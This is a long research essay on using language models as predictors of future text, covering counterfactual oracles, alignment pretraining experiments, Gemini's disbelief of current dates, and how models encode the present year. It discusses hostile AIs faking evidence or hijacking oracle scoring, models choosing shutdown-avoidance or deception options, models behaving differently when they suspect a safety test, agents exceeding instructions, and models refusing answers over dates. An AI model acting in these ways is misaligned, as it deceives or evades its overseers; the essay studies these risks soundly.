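All of these worlds may still contain people who read the model's predictions and act on them. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a design for an oracle, which in this literature means an AI that only answers questions. This counterfactual oracle answers as if nobody would ever read the answer, and it has no incentive to take its own influence into account.

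The mechanism relies on a rare random event called an erasure. After the oracle answers, there is a small chance that the answer stays hidden from everyone. An automatic system then waits to see what happens and scores the answer against the outcome. In all other cases the oracle receives a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read what it wrote. If E is 1 when an erasure occurs and 0 otherwise, the reward for answering o to a question about a quantity F is

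R = E × S(F, o)

Here S is a proper scoring rule, meaning that stating the true expected value gives the best average score. Negative squared error is a common example. The oracle gets zero reward when people read its answer, so it can't increase its reward by manipulating them. Its best strategy is to state the expected value of F given that an erasure occurs.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this on a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the forecast, profits ranged from 0 to 25. If people did see it, a company earned 70% of what it would otherwise have made plus 60% of the forecast. For a company that would otherwise have made 6, the network learned to forecast 6, and the company made 7.8 when people saw that forecast. A network that gave self-consistent forecasts would have answered 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. During training,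 the network's error fell to zero for the hidden forecasts but not for the published ones, as intended.

The experiment confirms that the scoring works in a toy economy. Predictions about research are much harder to score, since the system can only learn from questions whose answers become known and can be checked automatically. A forecast of the Alignment Forum in 20 years would give no feedback until then.

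People also have to avoid repeating a question after its answer is erased. If they ask a second oracle, the first may predict a world influenced by the second one's answer. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein expect this to happen in practice, because users who want an answer will ask again in different words. They also describe two companies whose oracles both forecast the price of semiconductors. Each oracle ignores its own influence but accounts for the other's published forecast, so together they can still produce a self-fulfilling forecast.

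To prevent this, the predicted world would have to be one where nobody has an oracle or can build one. Hudson and Treutlein don't know how to train an oracle to predict such a world, because no random event removes every oracle from the real world for long enough to collect data. They suggest that the oracle could instead predict what would happen if people received the output of a much simpler oracle, which would keep the predicted world close to ours.

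A reward-seeking oracle has another weakness. A hostile AI that appears before the scoring could take over the scoring system and offer full marks to any oracle whose answer had helped create it sooner. Such an offer wouldn't influence a pure predictor, which doesn't seek reward.

Hubinger and colleagues describe a counterpart for language models, which is to condition the model on a world where people have to ignore its output because of a random number. They are generally pessimistic about this approach, and even if it works perfectly, it removes only the effects of the model's own prediction. If the 40% risk in the example comes from AIs that other people build, the risk is still 40% after the erasure.

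### Changing what the model has read

A condition adds risk only because the predictor assigns it a low probability, so developers could change the predictor's training data. Lucassen and Hubinger consider leaving out documents that make a manipulative AI seem probable, which would lower the prior in the odds formula. They expect this to make the model less capable and so less useful for research.

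Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the closest experiment so far. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each, varying what the data contained about AI. For one model, they removed most discussion of AI, using a blocklist that flagged about 9% of the documents. For two others, they kept the ordinary data and added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs facing high-stakes decisions behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

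They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of scenarios, each with an aligned option and one that would help an AI avoid shutdown, gain resources or deceive its developers. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned option before any post-training. The synthetic documents covered the situations in the first set of questions but not those in the second.

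| Training data | Situations covered by the synthetic documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples had a far larger effect than removing bad ones. Unlike the effect of the bad examples, it also carried over to situations the documents didn't cover. Much of the difference remained after post-training. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of training gave most of the benefit, so a developer could try it without retraining a model from the beginning.

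The evidence that ordinary writing about AI makes models worse is less clear. A model choosing at random would pick the misaligned option half the time, so 45% and 51% are both close to chance. Tice and colleagues also trained each version only once, because of the cost.

The models lost little general ability. Averaged over seven benchmarks, scores fell by about one percentage point when the researchers removed AI discussion, and by two to four points when they added good examples. This loss is smaller than Lucassen and Hubinger feared, but the benchmarks tested skills such as factual recall, reasoning and arithmetic, not the ability to do AI research. A model that has read almost nothing about AI would presumably produce poor alignment research.

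The questions measure what a model expects an AI assistant to do when the model itself plays the assistant, but the odds calculation depends on the model's prior probability that a hidden AI exists elsewhere in the world. A model could learn that assistants behave well and still expect some other company's AI to take control. Nobody tested whether the training changed how these models explain an improbable report.

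If such training did lower the prior on hostile AIs, the predictions would become safer even though the new prior was wrong, because the model would be less likely to produce text like a hostile AI's. But it might then also predict researchers who see no serious problem to solve, and their work wouldn't help a user who wants research on the dangers of AI.

### When pauses really happen

Real events can also make a condition more plausible, without anyone altering the data. In September 2026 OpenAI stopped training its latest models, as Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. This was its second halt in three months, and it said it expected to pause again. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes an earlier two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models intended for release.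 After that pause, the company kept its largest planned run on hold while it trained and tested at a smaller scale. OpenAI has since promised to support international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop.

A model whose training data include this news should assign a higher probability to a reported pause than one trained in 2022 would. Suppose the probability it assigns to a pause without a manipulative AI rises from 0.1% to 2%. If the prior probability that a manipulative AI exists is 0.1%, and such an AI would certainly fake the pause, then the probability that one exists given a pause is about 5% instead of 50%.

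But the same news may raise the prior. The first halt followed a cyberattack on the AI startup Hugging Face, and the second followed the discovery that OpenAI's agents had exceeded their instructions on government websites. If reports like these raise the prior from 0.1% to 1%, the risk goes back up to 34%. They also strengthen the inference that a pause has some alarming cause.

These pauses are also very different from the ones that alignment researchers want to ask about. A single company stopped for a short time, and Condon quotes President Trump as saying that the US would not be "putting on brakes". Such a halt hardly changes the risk over 20 years. To change the risk much, a pause would have to bind every developer for most of that time, and a model that has read about OpenAI's pauses may still assign that a very low probability.

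## Do models predict the future or write fiction about it?

The arguments for and against asking about a later date both assume that the model predicts what would be written on that date. Given a header dated 2030, a model might instead write what someone today imagines 2030 will be like. The text would then reflect neither the research nor the AI systems of the coming years, so the user would be safe from a future AI but would learn nothing from future researchers.

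### Three ways to respond to a future date

Suppose a model's training data end in mid-2026, and a user gives it the header of an Alignment Forum post from March 2030. The model could make a forecast, estimating what will appear on the forum in 2030 and writing a typical example. It could write a pretence, the kind of text that people in 2026 produce under a 2030 date, such as a short story or an April Fools' post. Or it could respond with disbelief, attributing the date to a typo, a faulty clock or a test, and writing whatever fits that explanation.

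A pretence can be intelligent and well informed, but whoever writes it doesn't know what anyone will discover, as johnswentworth pointed out about fiction in general. Disbelief is harder to recognize, because a model that disbelieves may respond with a correction, a refusal or a cooperative answer that shows no doubt.

Hubinger and colleagues guessed that the models of 2023 mostly wrote fiction about the future rather than predicting it. Every document in the training data with a 2030 date is a story, a scenario or a mistake, because nobody has written anything in 2030 yet. But the data come from many years, and developers may train a model further on newer text. A model could therefore treat a 2030 date as genuine, though this depends largely on whether it has learned that data collection stops at a fixed date.

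Some invented numbers show how much. Suppose one in 100,000 documents collected by 2026 has a false 2030 date, while in a collection that ran past 2030, one document in 20 would have a genuine one. If the model gives a 1% chance that its text comes from the longer collection, then

P(genuine | 2030 header) = 0.01 × 0.05 / (0.01 × 0.05 + 0.99 × 0.00001) ≈ 98%

If the model gives that a one-in-a-million chance, the answer is 0.5%. A little uncertainty about when data collection ended is enough to produce a forecast, but a strict time limit almost rules out a forecast.

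A single continuation is rarely enough to tell whether the model is predicting the future or writing fiction about it, but many continuations, together with some direct questions, can show much more.

| What to look at | Forecast | Pretence | Disbelief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events after the training cutoff | Appear about as often as in real texts from that date | Too many dramatic or currently fashionable events | Missing, or labeled hypothetical |
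| The years in between | Taken for granted, as a writer in 2030 would | Explained to a reader in 2026, or forgotten | Questioned |
| The model's direct estimates of the same events | Consistent with the texts | Often different from the texts | May come with objections to the date |
| Extra evidence that the date is right | Changes little | May turn the text into a forecast | Should reduce the doubts |

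The most useful dates for such a test lie between the training cutoff and today, because researchers can compare the model's texts with what people wrote. Accurate texts could still be fiction, since a careful analyst writing a scenario in 2026 would also get many things right. Comparing the texts with the model's answers to direct questions helps tell the two apart. If a model gives an event a 20% chance when asked but mentions it in 60% of its posts, the posts may not be forecasts. They could still be accurate forecasts of what people will write if people write about the event much more often than it happens, so real posts are the better standard.

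Any test of this kind needs a reliable cutoff. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model may have information about events from a few months after its stated cutoff, so recall could be mistaken for prediction. The release date is a safer limit, although developers can later add newer information to the system prompt, the hidden instructions a model receives before the user's message.

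### Early tests on GPT-3.5

When Hubinger and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for texts from the future, it tended to use "today" to mean the real present rather than the date in the prompt, even when they explicitly told it not to. We would expect this if the model were writing fiction set in the future but not keeping the setting consistent.

They also showed text-davinci-002 excerpts from newspaper articles and asked whether they were authentic. The model often rejected articles dated after 2022 that it had accepted with earlier dates, even if nothing in the text pointed to a particular year. But its answers were inconsistent. It could reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same article dated 2100. It also accepted an article about the Democrats' success in midterm elections when the date fell in a year without midterms, and an article about snow in New York dated July.

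A model that checked whether the date fitted the text would have detected the snow in July. The rejections may therefore reflect a loose association between unfamiliar dates and fakes rather than an inference about when the training data ended. Judging an article is also a different task from continuing one, and a model's behavior on the two might be inconsistent. Hubinger and colleagues drew only a weak conclusion that GPT-3.5 treated text about the future as fiction. They also dropped the future-date example from their draft because of these tests.

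### Do stories about the future contain forecasts?

A story can still contain a good forecast. Pham and Cunningham (*Can Base ChatGPT be Used for Forecasting without Additional Optimization?*, 2024) tested this in mid-2023 on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose stated training cutoff was September 2021. They asked the models about events in 2022, either directly or by requesting a scene set in the future where a character reports what happened. Two research assistants submitted each prompt 100 times in total.

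In the stories, GPT-4 named Will Smith as the winner of the Academy Award for Best Actor every time, and Jessica Chastain as Best Actress 42% of the time. It failed to name the Best Picture winner. Direct questions did much worse, often worse than random guessing. As a check for leaked information, the researchers asked for winning lottery numbers and the last four teams in a basketball tournament, and neither kind of prompt produced them.

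These results don't show that fiction improves foresight, because the stories may simply have avoided a refusal. ChatGPT refused to answer direct questions about future inflation and unemployment, and Pham and Cunningham suspect that OpenAI had discouraged it from making predictions. The inflation figures also hint that ChatGPT may have been partly writing fiction rather than forecasting. In one scene, Jerome Powell, then chair of the US Federal Reserve, recited a year of economic data. His figures were less accurate when the prompt began by mentioning Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, although true and relevant news should usually help a forecaster.

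The advantage of stories disappeared with later models, which answer direct questions readily. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, tested 12 models on 464 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and gave them the same news articles with both kinds of prompt. One prompt asked for a probability, and the other asked for a script, set on the day the answer became known, in which the forecasters Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock discuss the outcome.

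Lu scored the answers with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.135 when asked directly and 0.199 with the script. Claude 3.6 Sonnet went from 0.181 to 0.235. Most of the other models also did worse with the script, though Qwen3-235B did very slightly better.

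So a model can have a better forecast available than the one it puts into a story. Part of the gap may come from the prompt's wording. Lu had to insist that the two experts were never wrong, because otherwise the models sometimes wrote scenes in which the experts regretted a mistaken prediction. Infallible characters tend to sound certain, and this score penalizes overconfidence. If an event has a 70% chance, an expert who says 95% can expect a score of 0.27, which is worse than the 0.21 expected for one who says 70%. Lu also explicitly asked for a script. With a plain header dated 2030, the model would have to infer whether it is writing fiction, and neither experiment tested that.

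### Gemini and the present day

The clearest cases of models disbelieving a date arose when users weren't asking about the future. Every released model is used after its training cutoff, so the current date is later than almost anything in its training data. Google's Gemini models often responded badly when told the current date.

Early reports appeared on Google's developer forum. In *Time craziness from the past*, a user told Gemini that the date was 29 March 2025 and sent a phone screenshot as proof, but Gemini called the screenshot hypothetical. A user in *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* wrote that Gemini 2 models either placed 2025 in the future or treated anything newer than their training data as a typo. In *Can't get AI studio to think today is NOT the future*, from around January 2026, a user showed a model a picture of a log dated 2026, and the model assumed that the logging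 software had a bug.

*Gemini 3 Pro is a vast intelligence with no spine* (Mowshowitz, 2025) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who tried Gemini 3 a day before its November 2025 release and could not get it to accept that the year was 2025. When he showed it recent articles and images, it called them all fakes and cited small details in the thumbnails as signs of AI generation. Karpathy thought he might have had an earlier version with an outdated system prompt. Another user reported that Gemini questioned the date in a substantial fraction of their coding sessions, and sometimes questioned the results of its own web searches.

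Jeff Kaufman's *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (February 2026) describes the same habit. Kaufman asked who leads the US Department of War. Gemini answered correctly, but its reasoning described the 2026 news reports it had found as satire or an alternate reality. When he asked for the most surprising events of 2026, it considered whether the system clock was wrong, whether he wanted predictions, and whether the setting was fictional. In another case it concluded that it was probably being tested on how it handles "future" information, and it treated the prompt's statement of the current date as further evidence of a test.

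These examples contain every variety of disbelief. Kaufman found that the final answers were nearly always reasonable, so a researcher who saw only those answers would have concluded that Gemini accepted the date.

These reports are still anecdotes, and people rarely post about a chatbot that accepts the year, so we can't tell from them how common the problem was. We also can't tell what caused it. Gemini might have learned during pre-training that text from after its cutoff is fake, as the theory of a strict time limit suggests, or its later training might have taught it to object.

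### The retraining experiment

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies how the company's models work internally, traced the cause in 2026. Its paper *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* is about supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the part of post-training in which a model learns to imitate example responses. To measure what they call date confusion, the researchers wrote 800 prompts asking for summaries of documents dated 2026. Another model then counted how often Gemini expressed doubt, in its reasoning or its answer, that the year was 2026.

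They sampled 10,000 prompts at random from the training data of Olmo 3, an open model that doesn't show the confusion. They then fine-tuned the base version of Gemini 3 Flash several times on these same prompts, each time with responses from a different source. One set of responses came from a larger Gemini model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Another was the original Olmo set, written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Two more came from the Chinese models Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1.

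Flash's outputs still expressed doubt about the date after training on Gemini's responses, but not after training on the other sets of responses. Because the base model and the prompts were the same each time, pre-training alone cannot explain the difference. When the researchers mixed Gemini and Olmo responses at random, this doubt rose smoothly with the share from Gemini.

They then looked for the responses that mattered most. In 734 of the 10,000 cases, the Gemini or Olmo response mentioned a date. They changed how the model trained on those cases alone, and the result was surprising.

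| The 734 cases that mention a date | The other 9,266 cases | Date confusion |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's responses | Olmo's responses | Present |
| Olmo's responses | Gemini's responses | Absent |
| Removed | Gemini's responses | Almost unchanged |

About 7% of the responses were therefore enough to cause the confusion. Replacing them prevented it, but deleting them hardly helped, which suggests that they were not the only source of the confusion.

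The team suggests that the remaining responses may contain mild versions of the doubt that nobody recognized, or that they may teach the model to be a Gemini-like assistant in general, which includes doubting dates. Under either explanation, a model trained after deletion alone infers how to treat dates from related behavior, while adding Olmo's responses gives it examples of treating a date as ordinary. Similarly, Tice and colleagues found that training models on stories about well-behaved AIs changed them much more than removing discussion of AI did.

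*Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* shows that post-training can create disbelief in a base model that would otherwise not express it. This makes chatbots weaker evidence about predictors, because a chatbot that calls 2030 fictional may be imitating the responses it was trained on, regardless of what its base model would have predicted. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* reports that most of Gemini's safety-related behavior was already present after pre-training and supervised fine-tuning, and that later reinforcement learning changed it little. The team doesn't extend that finding to other companies' models.

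The experiment can't establish that the versions of Flash that expressed no doubts made forecasts. The researchers counted only the doubts a model stated, and a model can summarize a document well while treating it as a story.

### Other models, and the suspicion of a test

Evidence from other model families is thinner. A reader who commented on Google DeepMind's post found in a quick comparison that two of Google's open Gemma models rejected dates as false, but not much more than a Qwen model from Alibaba. If that holds up, the behavior isn't specific to Google's models. How strongly a model rejects a date should also depend on which year it treats as current. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) tests which year that is with prompts that end in "Current year:".

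Many chat systems insert the current date into the system prompt. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) searched for the dates that would most change the answers of six open models from five companies. Llama-3.1-8B's score on a multiple-choice exam fell by 36.5 percentage points when the prompt gave a date in the year 3846. The two Llama models often refused to answer or objected to the date, in one case because "the knowledge cutoff date is December 2023, and the current year is 3846".

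Most of the harmful dates were in the past, including 1342, 1620, 1941 and 1963, so disbelief in the future doesn't explain the losses. Distance from the present doesn't explain them either. When Zahran and colleagues fixed the day at 14 July and tried years from 1 to 9999, Llama-3.1-8B never lost more than 5.2 points on that exam or on a set of math problems. Something about particular dates caused the refusals. The other four models had no statistically significant losses, so the reaction isn't universal, although a model can doubt a date and still answer correctly.

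A change in the output isn't by itself evidence of disbelief. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) ran nine models with every date in 2024. Between a model's best and worst dates, accuracy differed by up to 6 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and 14 on math problems, although none of the multiple-choice questions depended on the date. They found no trend over the year. A date that helped one model was about as likely to hurt another as to help it, and rewording the system prompt changed accuracy by about as much. Zahran and colleagues found that moving the date by a single day typically switched about 4% of answers between right and wrong. An experimenter who compares one prompt dated 2026 with one dated 2030 will therefore see differences whether or not the model reacts to the future, so the comparison needs many dates on both sides of the cutoff.

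Kaufman's example suggests that a future date can make a model suspect a test, but Google DeepMind's retraining experiment gives a reason to distinguish that suspicion from doubts about the date. In 2,327 of the 10,000 cases, one of the responses mentioned that the model might be in a simulation. Swapping or removing those cases changed date confusion no more than one would expect from their number, so talk of simulations doesn't seem to be the particular source of the doubts about dates.

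The kind of suspicion also matters. In an earlier study, Google DeepMind examined cases where Gemini's reasoning called an ethically difficult scenario artificial. Gemini behaved better than usual when it took the scenario for a trap or a safety test, and worse when it took it for a puzzle or a harmless simulation. The researchers don't claim that these interpretations caused the behavior, and they didn't vary the date. But if future dates have similar effects, two models that both disbelieve a 2030 header could write very different posts, one cautious because it suspects a test and the other careless because it thinks nothing is at stake. Researchers could check this by giving a model the same documents with dates before and after its cutoff and counting how often it mentions a test, which none of these studies did.

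### Would more evidence convince the model?

Hubinger and colleagues expected the confusion with fiction to be a minor problem, because a user can keep adding observations, such as endorsements and newspaper coverage, until a joke is no longer a plausible explanation.

Karpathy's experience with Gemini is less encouraging. He gave the model one piece of real evidence after another but could not convince it. Then he noticed that he had left the search tool off. Once he turned it on, the model searched the web and accepted that he had been right.

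The odds calculation explains why. The amount of evidence matters less than how easily a trickster or a tester could have supplied it. Suppose a model gives a 1% chance that the stated date is correct and that, when challenged, an honest user would send a confirming screenshot 90% of the time and a trickster 80% of the time. Ten such screenshots, if independent, multiply the odds by (0.9/0.8)¹⁰, or about 3.2, which raises the probability to only 3%. A search result that a trickster could fake one time in 1,000 would raise it from 1% to 91%. But if the model thinks the search tool may belong to the test, and sees a 50% chance of getting the same result even if the date is false, the result raises the probability from 1% to just 2%.

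Karpathy and Kaufman also had the advantage that their dates were correct, so the web was full of genuine evidence for them. A user asking about 2050 has no such evidence and must invent every article and endorsement, so a model that calls them fake is right. Hubinger and colleagues consider having a second model discard any invented evidence that looks artificial, and leaving out whatever is impossible to fake. But the gaps could also reveal that the prompt is fake. If an AI writes the evidence, the predictor may recognize that too and start predicting the AI's output.

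Evidence can also support a document's content without supporting its date. Endorsements may make a model assign a high probability to a full solution to alignment being genuine, but not to the year being 2036. The model's prediction then depends on a real solution existing today, which is much less likely than one existing in ten years. In the earlier example with an AI that fakes the result 1% of the time, asking for a result ten years ahead carried a 3% risk of getting that AI's work. If the model instead treats the date as false and gives people a 0.01% chance of already having a solution, the risk is about 9%, even though the prior for such an AI already existing is only 0.1%. Added evidence should therefore support the date at least as strongly as the content.

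Developers can avoid arguing with the model about dates by changing its training. The replacement of 734 responses suggests that they could stop a chatbot from objecting to dates with little effort. But a chatbot that has only learned not to object may accept a 2030 header and still write the same story that an author in 2026 would have written. Date tags, which state when each training document was written, are meant to teach the model what a date implies.

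## What date does a language model think it is?

A language model given a header dated March 2030 has to predict text from about four years ahead if it treats 2026 as the present, and about six years ahead if it treats 2024 as the present. The user can't tell from the header which date the model assumes, and that date is often earlier than the end of its training data.

### Four dates

People can easily confuse the date of a model's latest training document, the cutoff its developer publishes, the cutoff the model gives when asked, and the day somebody uses it. According to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, the training data of its small model Claude Haiku 4.5 run to July 2025. The model's published "reliable knowledge cutoff", which Anthropic defines as the date through which the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable, is February 2025. Anthropic was still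 offering the model in September 2026, 14 months after its training data ended.

These gaps matter for the earlier rule of conditioning only on events after the training data end. A user who relied on the published cutoff might invent an event in April 2025, even though Haiku 4.5 may well have been trained on real news from that month. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* points out that developers publish cutoffs to tell users when to start doubting a model's answers. Some cutoffs also cover only the pre-training data.

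In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) compared models' published cutoffs with the cutoffs the models gave and with what the models knew. They asked each model 1,713 questions about unpredictable news events from 2021 to 2025, such as the date of an actor's death. Another model scored the answers from 0 to 2, and an algorithm looked for dates when the average score changed abruptly.

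| Model | Published cutoff | Model's own answer | Measured drops in knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | April 2025 | February 2023, January 2025 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

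Of the 23 models with a published cutoff, 17 gave an earlier date when asked, six gave the same date and none gave a later one. Some of the early answers may come from ChatGPT conversations in newer models' training data, since GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had a cutoff of September 2021.

The measured dates are also uncertain. Post-training can teach a model to refuse questions about recent events even if it has read about them, and Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95% of the questions about events after December 2024. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the model's earlier drop, in February 2023, may mark the end of an initial phase of training. But at least a dozen models from nine developers drop in the same month. Nine companies probably didn't all change their data at once, so I suspect the cause is the questions or how much the web contains about the events.

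The cutoff a model reports can also affect how much of its knowledge appears in its answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives an example in which GPT-4o answered that there was no public record of Presidents Biden and Xi meeting in 2023. When the system prompt listed its cutoff as November 2023, the model gave the correct date, 15 November. This may have been a guess, because newspapers were already discussing a visit in October.

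### Reading the year from verb tense

A base model has had no post-training to teach it a cutoff, but its choice of verbs reveals roughly where its past ends. Suze van Adrichem, Aditi Bhaskar and colleagues at Stanford used this in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*. They gave models the words "In 1960 there", "In 2024 there" and so on, and compared the probabilities of the next word. The tense-based year is the first year y for which

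P(was or were | "In y there") < P(is, are or will | "In y there")

In tests of 13 base models with known training data, the year inferred from tense matched the cutoff year in four models, was one or two years early in eight, and was a year late in one. The average error was about 10 months. Adding a month to the prompt reduced the average error to nine months, although OLMo2-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, then gave January 2029, five years too late.

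The result also held for other sentences, including ones where the verb comes before the year, such as "The party was fun in 2024". It did not hold when the prompt named an event instead of a year. After "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there", the models still preferred the past tense, even though those games took place in 2026 and the training data ended in 2023.

The models' factual answers were much more out of date. The researchers asked for the latest instance of 18 recurring events, such as the most recent host of the Winter Olympics. Base models gave the answer that was correct at their cutoff only 4% of the time and a real but older answer, such as PyeongChang, the host in 2018, 81% of the time. A model can therefore switch tense at 2023 and still give facts from several years earlier as current.

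The other test uses ten prompts that call directly for the year, such as "Today, the year is". The stated year is the average of the answers. Before post-training, the small model OLMo2-1B had a stated year of 2011, and its answers had a standard deviation of 15 years. It assigned its chosen years a probability of only about 6%. After supervised fine-tuning, it completed all ten prompts with 2023, with an average probability of 60%.

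To find out what fine-tuning contributed, the researchers repeated it on altered data. The model consistently answered 2021 when they removed every example containing a year, and it answered 2223 when they moved every year forward by 200. Fine-tuning therefore taught the model to answer consistently, and the years in the examples largely determined what it answered.

### Why models place themselves too early

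People keep writing about a year long after it has ended. When developers collect training data, they get many documents about events from five years ago, but only what people have written so far about last month's events. The data therefore contains fewer documents about recent months than people will eventually write.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose people write 30 documents about each year before it begins, all in the future tense. They write 100 during the year, half of them in the past tense. They write 60 the year after, 40 the year after that, and 20 in each later year, all in the past tense. If developers stop collecting documents at the end of March 2026, they get the following.

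| Year discussed | Documents in the past tense | Documents in the present or future tense | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 175 | 80 | 255 |
| 2023 | 155 | 80 | 235 |
| 2024 | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| 2025 | 65 | 80 | 145 |
| 2026 | 5 | 50 | 55 |

2025 is the first year discussed more often in the present and future tenses than in the past tense, so a model that matched these counts would have a tense-based year of 2025, even though its data run into 2026. By the end of 2026, another 45 retrospective documents would bring the past-tense count for 2025 to 110, moving the tense-based year to 2026. A model that named the most frequently discussed year would do much worse, because the totals are higher for each earlier year.

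Real data have a similar pattern. In OLMo2's pre-training data, the year that most often followed the word "In" was 2008 in the first stage and 2010 in the second, although the data ran to 2023. The tense-based year is less affected because it depends on the balance of tenses within each year, not on how often people mention the year. In sentences beginning "In [year] there", the tense changed at 2020 in the first stage and at 2024 in the second. OLMo2-1B's own tense-based year moved from 2021 to 2023 between the stages.

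A good predictor could correct for the delay. In the example, it would expect exactly 55 documents about 2026 after three months, so finding 55 is evidence that collection stopped in March. But the model has to know how quickly writing about a year usually accumulates, which is hard to learn because many training documents don't say when they were written.

Web collection adds another delay. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, followed 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages month by month from 2016 to 2023 and measured which version each model predicted best. They call that version's date the effective cutoff. RedPajama's effective cutoff was in mid-2019, even though its data included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023. More than 80% of the Wikipedia text in that data came from versions older than 2023.

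The old versions came from copies on other websites, which new web crawls had collected again. Software for removing duplicates missed many of these copies because they differed slightly in wording or only in spacing. Models trained on an earlier collection, the Pile, had a sharp effective cutoff of March 2020 because the Pile's creators had deliberately included a fresh copy of Wikipedia three times. Cheng and colleagues found that a model trained without those repeats had an earlier effective cutoff.

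This method measures a model's knowledge of one source, so its estimate can differ from the date the model treats as the present. Across the 13 base models, estimates from Wikipedia versions missed the training cutoff by an average of 2.7 years, compared with about 10 months for estimates from verb tense. Most of these models date from 2023 or earlier, and developers may since have become better at removing old copies from training data. Even if they removed every old copy, there would still be a delay before people write about recent events.

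### Two years inside one model

The tense-based year and the stated year can agree after post-training, but they seem to come from different mechanisms. To study the tense-based year, van Adrichem and colleagues ran OLMo2-7B on two prompts with different years. They copied a single component of the model's internal activity at the last token of one year to the same place in the other prompt. In layers 4 to 22, they found a component that controlled the tense. Copying it from a past year to a future one, for instance, changed the model's output from "will" to "was".

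Transferring a random component gave the expected tense only 14% of the time, which is the share of pairs where the tense wasn't supposed to change. The transfer also worked with four-digit numbers from arithmetic problems in the early layers, but not in the later ones. So the model seems to process any number that looks like a year in the same way at first, and only later distinguish actual years from other numbers. The researchers compare this to how models recall facts, with the year as the subject and its tense as the fact.

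They found no such mechanism for the stated year. When they switched off parts of the network, the parts that mattered changed with the wording of the question. The most important place was often the first token of the prompt, even when it had nothing to do with time.

They then tried to move both years to a new target. The table gives the results for OLMo2-1B, with the stated year first and the tense-based year second.

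| Target | Year in the system prompt | Fine-tuning on shifted years | Editing the stated year | Editing the tense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 2008, 2020 | 2008, 2020 | 2008, 2022 | 2023, 2005 |
| 2029 | 2029, 2029 | 2030, 2029 | 2029, 2022 | 2023, 2029 |
| 2058 | 2058, 2030 | 2058, 2050 | 2058, 2022 | 2023, 2060 |
| 2223 | 2223, 2023 | 2223, 2022 | 2223, 2020 | 2022, 2223 |

The system prompts came from a larger test with 351 target years from 1900 to 2250. In that test, the stated year matched the target in 94.6% of cases, while the tense-based year matched it in 1.7%, or about six cases. Those six may be coincidences, because the tense-based year stayed between 2019 and 2030 regardless of the prompt.

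The 94.6% comes from a model whose fine-tuning included a system prompt stating the year. Without that preparation, the model gave the target year in only about half the cases, and the tense-based year moved just as often. Direct edits to the weights worked well on whichever of the two years they targeted but barely changed the other. Fine-tuning on shifted years came closest to moving both, but only for a few target years near the present.

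Newer models vary more. Qwen3.5-27B stated the right year every time, and its tense-based year matched the target in 53% of cases. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B also stated the right year every time, but its tense-based year matched in only 1% of cases. Gemma3-4B did better on tense (40%) than on the stated year (23%). The gap between stated and tense-based years isn't inevitable, but size alone doesn't remove it. None of these tests included the largest current models.

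### Do models separate the past from the future?

A change of tense at a particular year is one sign that a model treats the past and the future differently. Other researchers have looked for this distinction in the model's internal activity. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023) reports that a simple weighted sum of this activity recovers dates about as well as a more flexible method, so the model seems to arrange times along a line. In *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), models with a straighter line did better at tasks such as date arithmetic in widely used languages. But a model could arrange dates along a line without representing any of them as the present.

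Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Other Mind*, looked for the year that a model treats as the present by asking 12 models to rate the similarity of every pair of years from 1525 to 2524. They reasoned that a model should distinguish neighboring years most sharply near its own present, much as people find it easier to tell last year from this year than 1610 from 1611. Some of the larger models had a fairly clear present by this measure, which was 2024 for GPT-4o, 2020 for Qwen2.5-72B, 2011 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2010 for Llama-3.1-70B. The models also rated future years as more similar to one another than past years.

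Most of these points are earlier than the models' training cutoffs, as the argument about accumulating text would predict. But I wouldn't treat them as precise dates, because the ratings also depend on how similar the digits look. Li and colleagues fixed the reference year at 2025 when they analyzed the models' neurons, so that analysis doesn't show which year a model treats as current.

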